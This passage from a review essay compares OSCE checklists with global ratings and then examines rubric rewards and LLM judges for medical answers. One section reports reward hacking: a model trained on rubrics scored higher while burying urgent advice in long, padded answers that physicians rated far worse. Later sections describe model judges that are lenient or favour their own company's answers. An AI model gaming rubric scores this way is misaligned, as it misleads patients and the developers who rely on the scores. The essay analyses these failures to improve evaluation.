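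This is probably because experienced doctors skip questions they do not need. Suppose the woman with the headache were the case at an OSCE station, with a 20-item checklist that included her sleep, caffeine intake and family history of migraine. A student who does not know what is wrong asks about everything and gets 18 ticks. An experienced physician hears about her temple and jaw, asks about her eyesight and whether her scalp is tender, and spends the remaining time explaining why she needs treatment today. The physician might get only seven ticks, because the checklist has no item for recognizing which questions are no longer relevant.

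The result is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Participants also gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the physicians' advantage was in how examiners judged their interviewing. One form also measured content and the other process, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ticking items instead of rating quality.

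In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) looked for the difference by classifying everything that 42 people at the same three levels said in videotaped interviews. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. Every group averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds, or at least 90 per interview. At 90, the clerks would have asked about 68 questions and the physicians about 60, a fairly small difference. The physicians may also have asked questions that were not on the checklist, which a count cannot show.

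Surgeons' ratings of technical skill show a different pattern, with global ratings more consistent across stations than checklists. In *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales* (1998), Regehr, MacRae and colleagues had 53 surgery residents perform simulated operations at eight stations. Two surgeons marked each station; one filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating. Consistency between stations, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the rating that followed it and 0.85 for the rating alone.

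Checklist scores predicted 58.4% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71.1%. More senior residents evidently scored better on the checklist, and the global ratings added information that the checklist missed, which fits Polanyi's idea better than the Dreyfuses'. But a surgeon who recognises a senior resident, or guesses seniority from a confident manner, can easily give a higher global rating as a result. Such an impression is less likely to affect a checklist item such as whether the resident tied a particular knot.

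### Where checklists do as well

Detailed checklists and global ratings were equally reliable, both between examiners and between stations, in a 1996 experiment with 96 medical students at the end of their preclinical studies. The two formats also correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test. All the students went through the same eight stations, but examiners scored 39 of them with checklists and 57 with a single global rating per station, so no examiner's rating could reflect a checklist they had just filled in.

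A 2015 review pooled results from 45 studies of simulated tasks, about half of them in surgery. Agreement between raters was similar for checklists (0.81) and global ratings (0.78), but global ratings were more consistent between stations (0.80 against 0.69). This higher consistency could mean that global ratings capture a general ability, or that examiners at every station respond to the same irrelevant trait, such as confidence.

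The pooled correlation between checklists and ratings was 0.76. Even if both measured the same thing, disagreement between raters would limit the correlation between independently scored forms to about √(0.78 × 0.81), or 0.79. This rough calculation leaves little room for expertise that ratings capture and checklists miss. However, the same rater often completes both forms, and a shared impression then makes the formats look more alike than they are.

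In *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?* (2019), Wood and Pugh noted that the claim about expertise rested mainly on the 1999 experiment, which used only two stations, both in psychiatry. They analysed 27 stations from three exams taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training. Only one station showed the pattern critics of checklists would expect, in which ratings rose but checklist scores did not. This is good evidence that checklists can track progress during residency, but weaker evidence about doctors with many years of practice, the group that did badly on the checklist in 1999.

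How closely the formats agree also depends on the station. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, analysed 20 stations taken by 93 students at a Saudi medical college. The checklist score accounted for 35% to 87% of the variation in the global rating. The 35% came from a physical examination station where the average score was 98%, which left little variation in checklist scores with which to predict the global rating. History stations ranged from 40% to 85%, although Khan and Khan associate the weaker relations with history taking.

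A large gap between checklist scores and global grades can also be a sign that a station is faulty. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, developed measures for finding such stations. Developers could check reward rubrics similarly by looking for questions where the answer the rubric scores highest is often not the one physicians prefer.

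### Which items, and how much they count

The checklists in these studies differed greatly, which probably explains some of the conflicting results. Exam designers have not always chosen items carefully. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* cites a review of 29 papers on developing such exams. Only 41% of the papers described how the checklist was developed, and none reported basing it on the available literature.

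*Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) tested a more selective approach. Teachers at four Chicago-area medical schools wrote six cases with about 20 checklist items each, and four clinicians then picked the items that helped distinguish between the competing diagnoses. Among 155 final-year students, these items separated stronger from weaker performers better than the full lists did (average discrimination 0.42 versus 0.28). The actors who filled in the checklists also marked these items more accurately.

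Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform the other items without thinking, so those items add noise to the score. On the shorter list, an experienced doctor who goes straight to the decisive question would lose fewer points. But the study included no experienced doctors, and overall reliability improved only slightly. The generalizability coefficient rose from 0.504 to 0.533, a smaller increase than adding a seventh case would have produced.

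Another approach is to let examiners record how well a candidate did something. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* reports that a checklist with items scored on a five-point scale separated levels of expertise among 45 physicians performing heart scans, as did a global rating. The graded items may explain why the checklist could separate them.

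Weights can also bring a checklist closer to expert judgment. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) examines a final-year exam at Leeds in which some items combine several related actions. For example, taking a history of falls and risk factors for pressure ulcers is scored 0, 1 or 4, while adequate hand hygiene is scored 0 or 2. When the researchers rescored the exam with equal points for every item, the result changed for eight students. These were 3% of all students and, by the researchers' estimate, about 30% of the borderline group.

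The original weights matched examiners' global grades slightly better than the simpler scheme did, with an R² of 0.53 against 0.51. But the simpler scheme also removed credit for partial performance, so the difference may not be due to weighting alone. The same examiner gives the grade and fills in the checklist, so a closer match does not prove that the scores are more valid.

These improvements make checklists and global ratings less different. To decide whether a student took a history of falls well enough for four points instead of one, an examiner has to judge quality, as in a global rating, but for a smaller part of the performance.

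### A reward rubric that penalises expertise

When developers train on a rubric, the policy takes the place of the candidate and a model judge takes the place of the examiner. The standard formula for the reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes it, is:

reward = (points for criteria met − penalties) / total positive points

Any result below 0 counts as 0.

Students adapt to what examiners score. *Medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations* reports that some students were so preoccupied with the checklist that they focused on asking questions instead of interpreting the answers. In *Influences of OSCE design on students' diagnostic reasoning*, students used more diagnostic reasoning when studying for a station that required it than for a routine examination of a healthy patient. A policy has far more opportunity to adapt during training. In *Scoring Higher,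 Answering Worse*, the policy generated 512 answers at each of 300 training steps, more than 150,000 scored answers in total.

Suppose a physician writes the rubric below for the woman with the headache. Answer A is still the three-sentence reply that names the danger and tells her to get help today. Answer C, a new reply, is two pages long. It discusses tension headaches and strained jaw joints, then painkillers, then other causes before reaching temporal arteritis near the end, where it correctly tells her to get help today.

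| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get medical help today | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Names temporal arteritis as a possible cause | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Explains the risk to her sight | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lists other causes of headache | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains jaw-joint and dental causes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists further warning signs | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Describes the tests | 4 | 0 | 4 |
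| Describes the treatment | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Suggests pain relief | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **50** | **24** | **50** |

C gets a reward of 1.00 and A gets 0.48, but a physician who worries that the patient will stop reading before the end would choose A. HealthBench includes a physician-written criterion for this problem, which requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

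Changing the points in the table cannot fix the ranking, because C meets every criterion that A meets and so scores at least as high under any positive weights. The rubric needs either a criterion that only A meets, such as "puts the advice to get help today in the first two sentences", or a negative criterion that applies only to C, such as "puts urgent advice after material she does not need".

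Either one has to be worth more than C's 26-point lead. A 10-point penalty, as large as the credit for sending her for help today, still leaves C at 0.80. A 30-point penalty lowers it to 0.40, below A. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, uses similarly heavy penalties. It deducts 6 points for one invented citation and awards 5 for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right.

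A physician may not want to give the position of a sentence almost three times as many points as the advice in it. Shortening the list, as Yudkowsky and colleagues did, may be better. If the rubric keeps only the first three criteria and adds 6 points for putting the urgent advice first, A scores 30 out of 30 and C scores 24, for rewards of 1.00 and 0.80. Those 6 points are enough to rank A above C because the optional material no longer earns anything.

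*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, with a clause that makes the group fail in certain cases. If the first three criteria form a group that fails when the answer buries the urgent advice, C loses those 24 points. It still earns 26 for everything else and beats A by 0.52 to 0.48. The paper acknowledges that an answer can still make up for failing one group by passing another.

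The researchers found the same incentive in real rubrics before any training. They edited answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer was right for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. All these scores came from model judges. The score on the physicians' criteria also fell with two other judges, but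 much less with one of them, so it is more certain that the score fell than how far.

Neither tripling the weight of critical criteria nor halving the maximum length helped. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give a single rating from 1 to 10, much like the global rating that Regehr's surgeons gave after filling in a checklist, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.7. Adding a criterion that the answer should address what the user asked and suit that user raised the score to 34.2 with the ordinary sum and to 44.1 with the single rating. All of these results were below the untrained model's 54.1.

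Negative criteria are rare in practice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding faults. They note that it is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. Some templates do include negative criteria, such as the one in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which has a category for pitfalls.

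A physician writing a checklist cannot anticipate every error. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors into medical answers and checked whether rubrics caught them. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, even though they were also among those on which all the reviewing clinicians agreed. A wrong answer that covers the right topics can therefore score highly. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites similar evidence from nine fields, including medicine, where covering more of an expert's checklist was only weakly related to accuracy.

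### What experts left out and what they cannot say

A missing criterion does not show that the judgment behind it is tacit. Any physician could explain why urgent advice should come first, but the headache rubric omits that criterion. To call a judgment tacit is to make the stronger claim that experts respond to things they cannot name even when asked.

Research on doctors' gut feelings about sick children comes close to testing whether checklists miss part of expert judgment, because researchers can check whether the feeling predicts anything beyond the signs the doctor recorded. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, a study of children with respiratory infections, found that the feeling was associated with later hospital admission, but the association disappeared after adjusting for wheezing and recession (skin pulling in around the ribs as the child breathes). For predicting admission,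 at least, a short list of physical signs would have worked as well as gut feeling.

A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional, and child and family factors that affect when seriously ill children reach hospital describes a study with a different result. Some doctors felt that something was wrong even though they had assessed the child's illness as not severe. Acting on that feeling might have caught two of six missed cases, but with 44 false alarms. One correct alarm in 23 may be worthwhile for a rare and dangerous illness, although two cases are too few to rely on.

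Even a doctor's gut feeling about a child may come largely from something the doctor could write down. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* reports a Belgian study of 3,980 children in which parental concern was the factor most strongly associated with a doctor's gut feeling. The odds of such a feeling were about 27 times as high when the parents were worried. A checklist could easily include a question about whether the parent is unusually worried.

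The surgeons' global ratings may be similar. They accounted for about 30% of the variation in training level that the checklist left unexplained, but a better checklist might have captured some of this. To find out, researchers could ask raters what they had noticed, add it to the checklist, and repeat the test until new items stopped explaining more of the variation. Any variation that the ratings still explained beyond the checklist would be the best estimate of tacit judgment, though it could reflect shared biases as well as skill.

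The 2002 study of interviews is a partial attempt at this. Hodges and colleagues thought they could see characteristic patterns in how experts organised an interview, but found them "subtle and not amenable to counting and classification". This may be due as much to the limits of one coding scheme and 42 participants as to the nature of expertise. Written answers also lack some of what examiners respond to, such as a doctor's tone of voice, so less of a physician's judgment of them may be tacit.

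Developers need different methods to get unwritten and truly tacit judgments into the reward. A physician needs to state an omitted criterion only once, and a model judge can then apply it to thousands of answers. A judgment that physicians cannot state has to be learned from examples, such as their preference labels or overall scores, which they can give without knowing their reasons. The reward model can learn the pattern if it is visible in the answers and occurs often enough. Synthetic labels will reflect it only if the model judge has learned it from its own training data or from examples of physicians' choices, because nobody can describe it in the judge's instructions.

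## How closely language models reproduce clinicians' ratings

A model judge can replace clinicians only if it rates answers much as they would. Researchers have tested this by having models grade medical students in the examiner's role, and by having physicians and models score the same AI answers.

### Models as OSCE examiners

*The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 as an evaluator of eleven students in Japan. Each student spent 12 minutes interviewing and examining a simulated patient with stomach pain, then wrote up the case. Two physicians watched a video of each session, read the write-up and agreed on scores from 1 to 6 in six areas. ChatGPT-4 was given the write-up and a transcript because it could not take video in January 2024.

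The model's median total score was 30 out of 36, and the physicians' was 24. The intraclass correlation between the model's and physicians' ratings was 0.00 for the total score. The highest correlation for any area was 0.36, for history taking, but with only 11 students, its 95% confidence interval was −0.32 to 0.78.

Yokose and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the missing video. This could explain the high scores for physical examination, which a transcript barely records, but it doesn't explain the other results well. ChatGPT-4's scores were most inflated for the written notes and the management plan, with a median of 6 compared with the physicians' 4, even though it had the full notes. On communication, where video should matter a lot, the two medians were equal. Perhaps the physicians marked down notes that did not match the video. ChatGPT-4 could have compared the notes with the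 transcript, but its instructions led it to score these areas from the notes alone. At least some of the inflation therefore seems to come from the model or its instructions.

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model under more favorable conditions. At a Beijing teaching hospital, 92 students interviewed a virtual patient by voice, so there was no physical examination for the model to miss. One of ten faculty members scored each interview out of 100, and so did DeepSeek-V3, using a prompt that the researchers had refined on 45 earlier interviews. The ICC between the model's and faculty members' scores was 0.51 overall, 0.54 for gathering information (about 40 checklist items) and 0.29 for communication (ten broader criteria).

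The low figure for communication may be due as much to the faculty as to the model. The faculty gave most students 47 to 49 points out of 50, which left few differences to agree on. Differences between faculty members accounted for 52% of the variation in communication scores that the model's score and the case did not explain. When Gao and colleagues compared each of the ten faculty members with the model separately, the ICCs for total scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.93, all higher than the pooled 0.51. Each of these ICCs is based on only eight to ten students, but differences in strictness between faculty probably lowered the pooled figure.

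In Gao and colleagues' data, the model seems to have been relatively harsh on weaker students, although they conclude that it was relatively generous. The faculty score minus the model's score grows as performance falls, and the model's lowest total was 77, whereas the faculty's was 84. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the reluctance to give low marks that Gingerich and colleagues found among supervisors.

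A transcript may be enough for a language model to rate some communication skills. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of conversations with a simulated patient who had advanced cancer. Professional actors who play patients in medical training scored how well each participant empowered the patient, was explicit and showed empathy. Some of the actors had played the patient in the conversations, and four others watched the video. GPT-5.4 read only an automatic transcript. Its ICC with the average human score was 0.75, and the ICCs between human raters ranged from 0.60 to 0.78.

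This result somewhat overstates the model's agreement with human raters. The researchers used the same recordings to choose GPT-5.4 from ten model configurations, and they rescaled each human rater's scores to a common range, which removes much of the difference in strictness. They also compared the model with an average of five sources but each human with an average of four. When they compared the model with only the four video raters, its ICC was 0.70, still within the human range. None of the raters was a physician scoring medical content.

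GPT-5.4's ratings matched the human average least closely on explicitness, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.67 for empathy. Missing vocal and facial cues are probably not the main reason, because they should affect ratings of empathy more than ratings of explicitness, which depends on the words. All ten configurations had the same weakness, and Hasan and colleagues do not know why. The explicitness scale itself may be hard to apply, but they do not report how well the human raters agreed on each skill.

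Yokose and colleagues propose separating the two explanations by having some physicians score the transcript and others the video. The difference between the two groups would show what the transcript leaves out, and any difference between a model and physicians reading the same transcript would be a difference in judgment. This problem mostly does not arise when the task is to rate AI answers, because the physician and the model read the same text.

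### Frontier judges on physicians' rubrics

The broadest comparison of this kind uses GRAND-ROUNDS, a dataset that Buckley and colleagues assembled to develop PrecepTron. It contains 9,217 scores from seven studies in which 11 physicians graded answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The researchers tested language models as judges on five tasks. In two, physicians had scored lists of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5, one for difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the other for real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The other three used a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning, separate rubrics for decisions about managing a patient, and a 10-point rubric for consultation notes.

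The table shows how often each judge agreed with the physicians, with weighted kappa in brackets. Two scores count as agreeing if they differ by at most one point on the 0-to-5 scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks. The last column compares physicians with each other on answers that at least two of them scored.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Physicians |
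|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published cases | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Management | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency patients | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

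On consultation notes and emergency patients, Claude agreed with physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other, but on diagnostic reasoning it agreed with them only 28% of the time. Much of that disagreement comes from Claude giving lower scores. Physicians gave the reasoning answers 74% of the available points on average, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A judge that ranked every answer exactly as the physicians did but scored each one 15 points lower would have 0% agreement by this measure, even though its preference labels would all match theirs.

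GPT-5 and Claude may still rank answers poorly. Weighted kappa also falls when a judge is uniformly harsh, so neither measure captures ranking alone, which matters most for preference labels.

Where the scores themselves serve as rewards, a fixed correction would not work for Claude, because its bias changed direction between two tasks that used the same scale. It was the harshest of the three judges on the published cases, giving 71% of the points where physicians gave 88%, and the most lenient on emergency patients, giving 82% where physicians gave 78%. Averaging the three judges did not solve the problem, because the average is too strict when two of the three are. The average agreed with physicians on 83% of the published cases, fewer than GPT-5 alone, and on 44% of the reasoning answers, far fewer than Gemini alone.

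### What a few scored cases add

The frontier judges were given the physicians' rubric but no examples of how this panel applied it. To build PrecepTron, Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on answers the panel had scored, covering between 2 and 46 cases per task. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

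Agreement rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The largest gain was on diagnostic reasoning, where agreement rose from 46% to 61% and kappa from 0.62 to 0.80. The training data for this task was 93 scored answers to just two cases. The researchers tested the judge on other cases, so it had learned something more general than the right scores for those two.

Putting the same physician-scored examples into the prompt worked much less well than training on them. With five examples, Qwen3-32B improved on some tasks, but its agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. Buckley and colleagues also tried GEPA, a program that writes candidate prompts, tests them against the physicians' scores and keeps the best. With GEPA, agreement on management decisions fell from 72% to 63%. One explanation is that a panel's habits, like experts' own criteria, are hard to write down as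 instructions, but a model can learn them from examples during training. However, the researchers tried these prompting methods only with Qwen3-32B. Stronger models might make better use of five examples, and the comparison with PrecepTron would be fairer if the frontier judges had also been given examples.

On emergency patients, training raised agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. Weighted kappa squares the size of each miss, so one score that is five points off counts as much as 25 scores that are one point off. Kappa can therefore fall even when more of the judge's scores land within a point of the physicians' scores, if the remaining misses get larger. Part of the drop is probably chance, since kappa averaged 0.63 over three training runs. Another possible cause is that the emergency and published cases shared one set of trained weights. Physicians had scored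 the published cases higher, so training on them may have raised the judge's scores on emergency cases too. On this task, all three frontier judges had a higher kappa than PrecepTron, and a higher kappa than the physicians had with each other.

### Judges that agree with physicians better than physicians do

Several recent studies report that a model judge matches physicians' ratings better than individual physicians do. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare and had two physicians mark whether a model's answers met each criterion. A physician-led review settled the disagreements, leaving 997 final labels. The best of nine judges, the fairly small open model Qwen3.8-27B, had an F1 of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.70 against these labels, compared with 0.76 and 0.51 between the two physicians. Larger models were no better,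 with an F1 of 0.85 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.80 for GPT-6.1-Sol.

The judges scored higher than the physicians, but on an easier test. The researchers compared each judge with settled labels and each physician with another physician, who also makes mistakes. For a yes-or-no criterion, the settled label has to match one of the two physicians whenever they differ. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, so if the review left those labels alone, they matched the settled labels on an average of about 88% (75.6% plus half of the other 24.4%). The best judge's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to roughly 85% agreement if about half the criteria were met. The 88% overstates the physicians' accuracy, since their own votes helped to set the labels, but the study gives little reason to think that the judge was better than they were.

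The same thing happens with numerical scores. If any two physicians' scores correlate at 0.50, and a judge's scores also correlate at 0.50 with each physician's, then the judge agrees with the physicians exactly as well as another physician would. Yet the judge's scores correlate at 0.58 with the average of two physicians' scores and at 0.61 with the average of three, because averaging removes some of the physicians' individual errors.

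Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, made a fairer comparison. Physicians wrote detailed criteria for interpreting laboratory reports and linked each medical claim to a passage in its source. Three other physicians and an automated grader then judged whether one model's answers met 1,296 of these criteria. The researchers compared the grader with the majority verdict of the three physicians, and each physician with the other two. A fourth physician settled disagreements between those two, so every comparison used roughly the verdict of three people. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.93 and the physicians' average was 0.90.

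| What the criterion concerns | Grader's macro-F1 | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Finding the relevant clinical information | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Critical errors | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Matching the right evidence | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recommendation | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.85 | 0.80 |

This is the best evidence that a model can mark criteria as well as a physician. The criteria are narrow and come with their evidence, which probably helps because it leaves less to the judge's discretion than a rating of overall quality would. The grader did worse than the physicians only on critical errors, where a miss could do the most harm. The confidence interval there runs from 0.83 to 0.97, so the difference could easily be due to chance. All the answers came from a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the study does not show how well the grader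 would mark answers written in other styles.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, the best of nine model judges agreed with the physician consensus almost as closely as a physician agreed with the rest of the panel (kappa 0.69 versus 0.71). Physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge, and they did so more often on questions they found hard. But seven of the nine judges abstained in about 0.5% of cases or fewer, and two of the strongest never did. Developers who trained on these labels could not tell from them which questions a physician would have left to someone else.

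### When the patient leaves something out

Patients often omit important details. Suppose the woman with the headache had ended her message after mentioning her jaw, without giving her age or saying that it hurts to chew. A good answer would ask about both or explain what would make the headache urgent. Confidently explaining tension headaches would be a mistake, even if she turned out to have one.

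In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Four models answered, and four model judges decided whether each answer dealt properly with the missing information. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The stricter clinician approved 52% of them and the other approved 70%. On the same answers, the judges' approval rates were 66% for Grok 4.3, 72% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 80% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 84% for GPT-5.5.

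All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The two clinicians had a kappa of just 0.47 with each other. Their approval rates and overall agreement imply that the more lenient clinician approved 11 answers that the stricter one rejected, and rejected only two that the stricter one approved. Whether the judges are too lenient therefore depends partly on which clinician is right. Siding with the stricter one may make sense for a safety criterion, but that choice depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the agreement figures don't show.

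Adding judges did not remove the leniency. All four judges approved 31 of the 50 answers, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those and the more lenient clinician rejected five. If the judges' mistakes were independent, all four would rarely approve a bad answer. They probably rely on similar signs that an answer is careful, perhaps because they were trained on similar text. Agreement with the stricter clinician was highest when an answer was accepted only if all four judges approved it (kappa 0.56), and nearly as high with Grok alone (0.55). Accepting any answer that at least two judges approved gave a kappa of 0.30. With 50 answers, these differences are only suggestive.

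The deletions were crude. Afrasyab, a physician, judged that 14 of the 33 different prompts in this sample could still be answered and that 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks. Restricting the analysis to clinical questions with something important missing widened the gap between the judges and the human majority from 21 to 29 percentage points. However, Afrasyab selected these questions and was also one of the three people whose votes made up that majority.

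The study also tested whether judges favour their own company's models. GPT-5.5 marked 14% of its own answers as faulty, while the other three judges marked 30% of them as faulty. Since GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model, Afrasyab estimates that favouring its own answers accounts for about ten percentage points of the difference, though this estimate is uncertain. In the German study, four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic sign of the same bias in three frontier judges. Developers who use a model to judge its own answers therefore need to check for this bias in their own setting.

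### The same scores for different reasons

High agreement on a test set shows that a judge usually reaches the same verdict as physicians on answers like those in the set. But agreement on ordinary answers does not show whether the judge relies on the medical content or on something that usually goes with it, such as the right terms or good organisation. Similarly, one preference label does not show which feature of answer A led the clinician to prefer it.

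Buckley and colleagues tested how little information GPT-5 needed by giving it only the opening words of published cases and having PrecepTron score its diagnoses. One opening described a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 listed an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders, and PrecepTron gave the list a 5, which means that it includes the correct diagnosis. The woman actually had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of treatment for an irregular heartbeat. Buckley and colleagues call the score borderline and suggest that PrecepTron may have learned leniency from the physicians. This seems too generous, because none of the three diagnoses is close to the real one. PrecepTron may instead have scored how well the list fit the symptoms.

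In other cases, the problem was the rubric. GPT-5 was given the first 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) of a case about a 65-year-old man who was tired and losing weight. It suggested depression, a hidden cancer, particularly of the bowel, and heart failure. The man had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The answer still earned at least 80% of the points, because the rubric rewards well-argued reasoning even when the conclusion is wrong. Buckley and colleagues suspect that such rubrics let models score well with good guesses. Even if a judge applied such a rubric exactly as physicians do, a developer might learn little from the scores about whether a model can follow a case as new facts come in.

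Agreement among the model judges is even weaker evidence. In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders* (Huang, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), six models and three surgeons graded the models' answers to three surgical cases. Cronbach's alpha was 0.70 for the model graders and −0.92 for the surgeons. A negative alpha means the surgeons' scores tended to move in opposite directions, which can easily happen with three graders who have had no joint training. The models were more consistent, but this would also be true if they all rewarded the same confident style.

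To find out which qualities affect a judge's ratings, researchers need answers that have some good qualities but lack others. They could take answer A for the woman with the headache, keep everything it says about arteritis, and change only "today" to "next month". A physician's rating should fall sharply. If the judge's rating barely changes, it was rewarding the name of the disease. They could also make the wording clumsier without changing the advice, which should lower the rating only slightly. A few dozen such pairs might reveal more about what determines a judge's ratings than thousands of ordinary answers.

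Buckley and colleagues tested whether the AI-written answers in PrecepTron's training data had taught it to give high scores to anything that sounded like AI. They trained another version only on answers written by humans, compared the two, and found no evidence of this shortcut. That makes the shortcut a less likely explanation for the high agreement on diagnostic reasoning, although a judge model could use many other shortcuts.

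### Why each criterion needs its own check

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project that builds medical models with fully public data and code, includes the test closest to preference labelling. Clinicians had compared pairs of answers to difficult cases, and the researchers selected 576 pairs for which all the clinicians who reviewed them preferred the same answer. A model judge, Gemma-4-31B, compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. Its kappa with the clinicians was 0.58, or 0.72 without ties. If the first and second answers each won about half the time, a kappa of 0.72 means that the judge disagreed with the clinicians on roughly one in seven of the pairs without ties.

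These were also the easier pairs, because the test leaves out every pair on which clinicians disagreed. In those pairs, presumably either one answer was only slightly better or the choice depended on what a clinician valued. The judge is therefore likely to agree less often with a single clinician on randomly chosen pairs.

When the judge and the clinicians compared the same answers on five separate criteria, kappa was between 0.57 and 0.61 for four of them, including clinical soundness and clarity, but only 0.31 for safety. Kappa between clinicians was also 0.31 for safety, so the judge matched the human level there while agreeing with the clinicians only slightly more than chance would predict. Many pairs may not differ in safety, which would lower kappa for everyone, as the rare "unfit" verdicts did for the dogs' eyes. Either way, the overall kappa of 0.58 gives almost no information about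 whether the judge can recognise the safer answer.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that Williams and colleagues (2026) found similar differences across eleven criteria when they compared five model judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and pooling the judges' votes improved agreement only slightly. Bokov and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare a judge with physicians on each criterion separately, because a judge that does well on factual completeness, for example, may still do poorly on treatment or safety.

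Six physicians rated AI second opinions on 110 published cases. A search program then wrote instructions for a language-model judge of these opinions, with a separate set for each of nine criteria. It chose the instructions that gave the smallest average error against the physicians' ratings on 80 cases, and the other 30 cases were kept for checking. Because each criterion had its own search, a better match on one could not make up for a worse match on another.

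A total score hides such differences for two reasons. First, errors on separate criteria partly cancel when they are added up. In Hasan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's correlations with the human raters averaged 0.63 across the three skills, but its correlation for the total was 0.76. Second, important criteria may be too few to affect the total, like the two pairs in a hundred that depended on a warning sign.

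Checking each criterion separately takes more data than calculating one overall figure, especially when failures are rare. If a test contains 20 answers that miss an emergency and the judge catches 16 of them, its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If such answers are rare, random sampling would need thousands of answers to find enough of them. Writing or collecting dangerous answers on purpose takes less work. Buckley and colleagues similarly recommend including answers from weak models, because a set drawn only from a strong model contains few bad answers for a judge to learn from.

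## How errors in labels change the learned reward

Labels from two model judges can disagree with clinicians equally often and still lead to very different learned rewards, because the effect of the errors depends on which comparisons are mislabeled.

### Random flips

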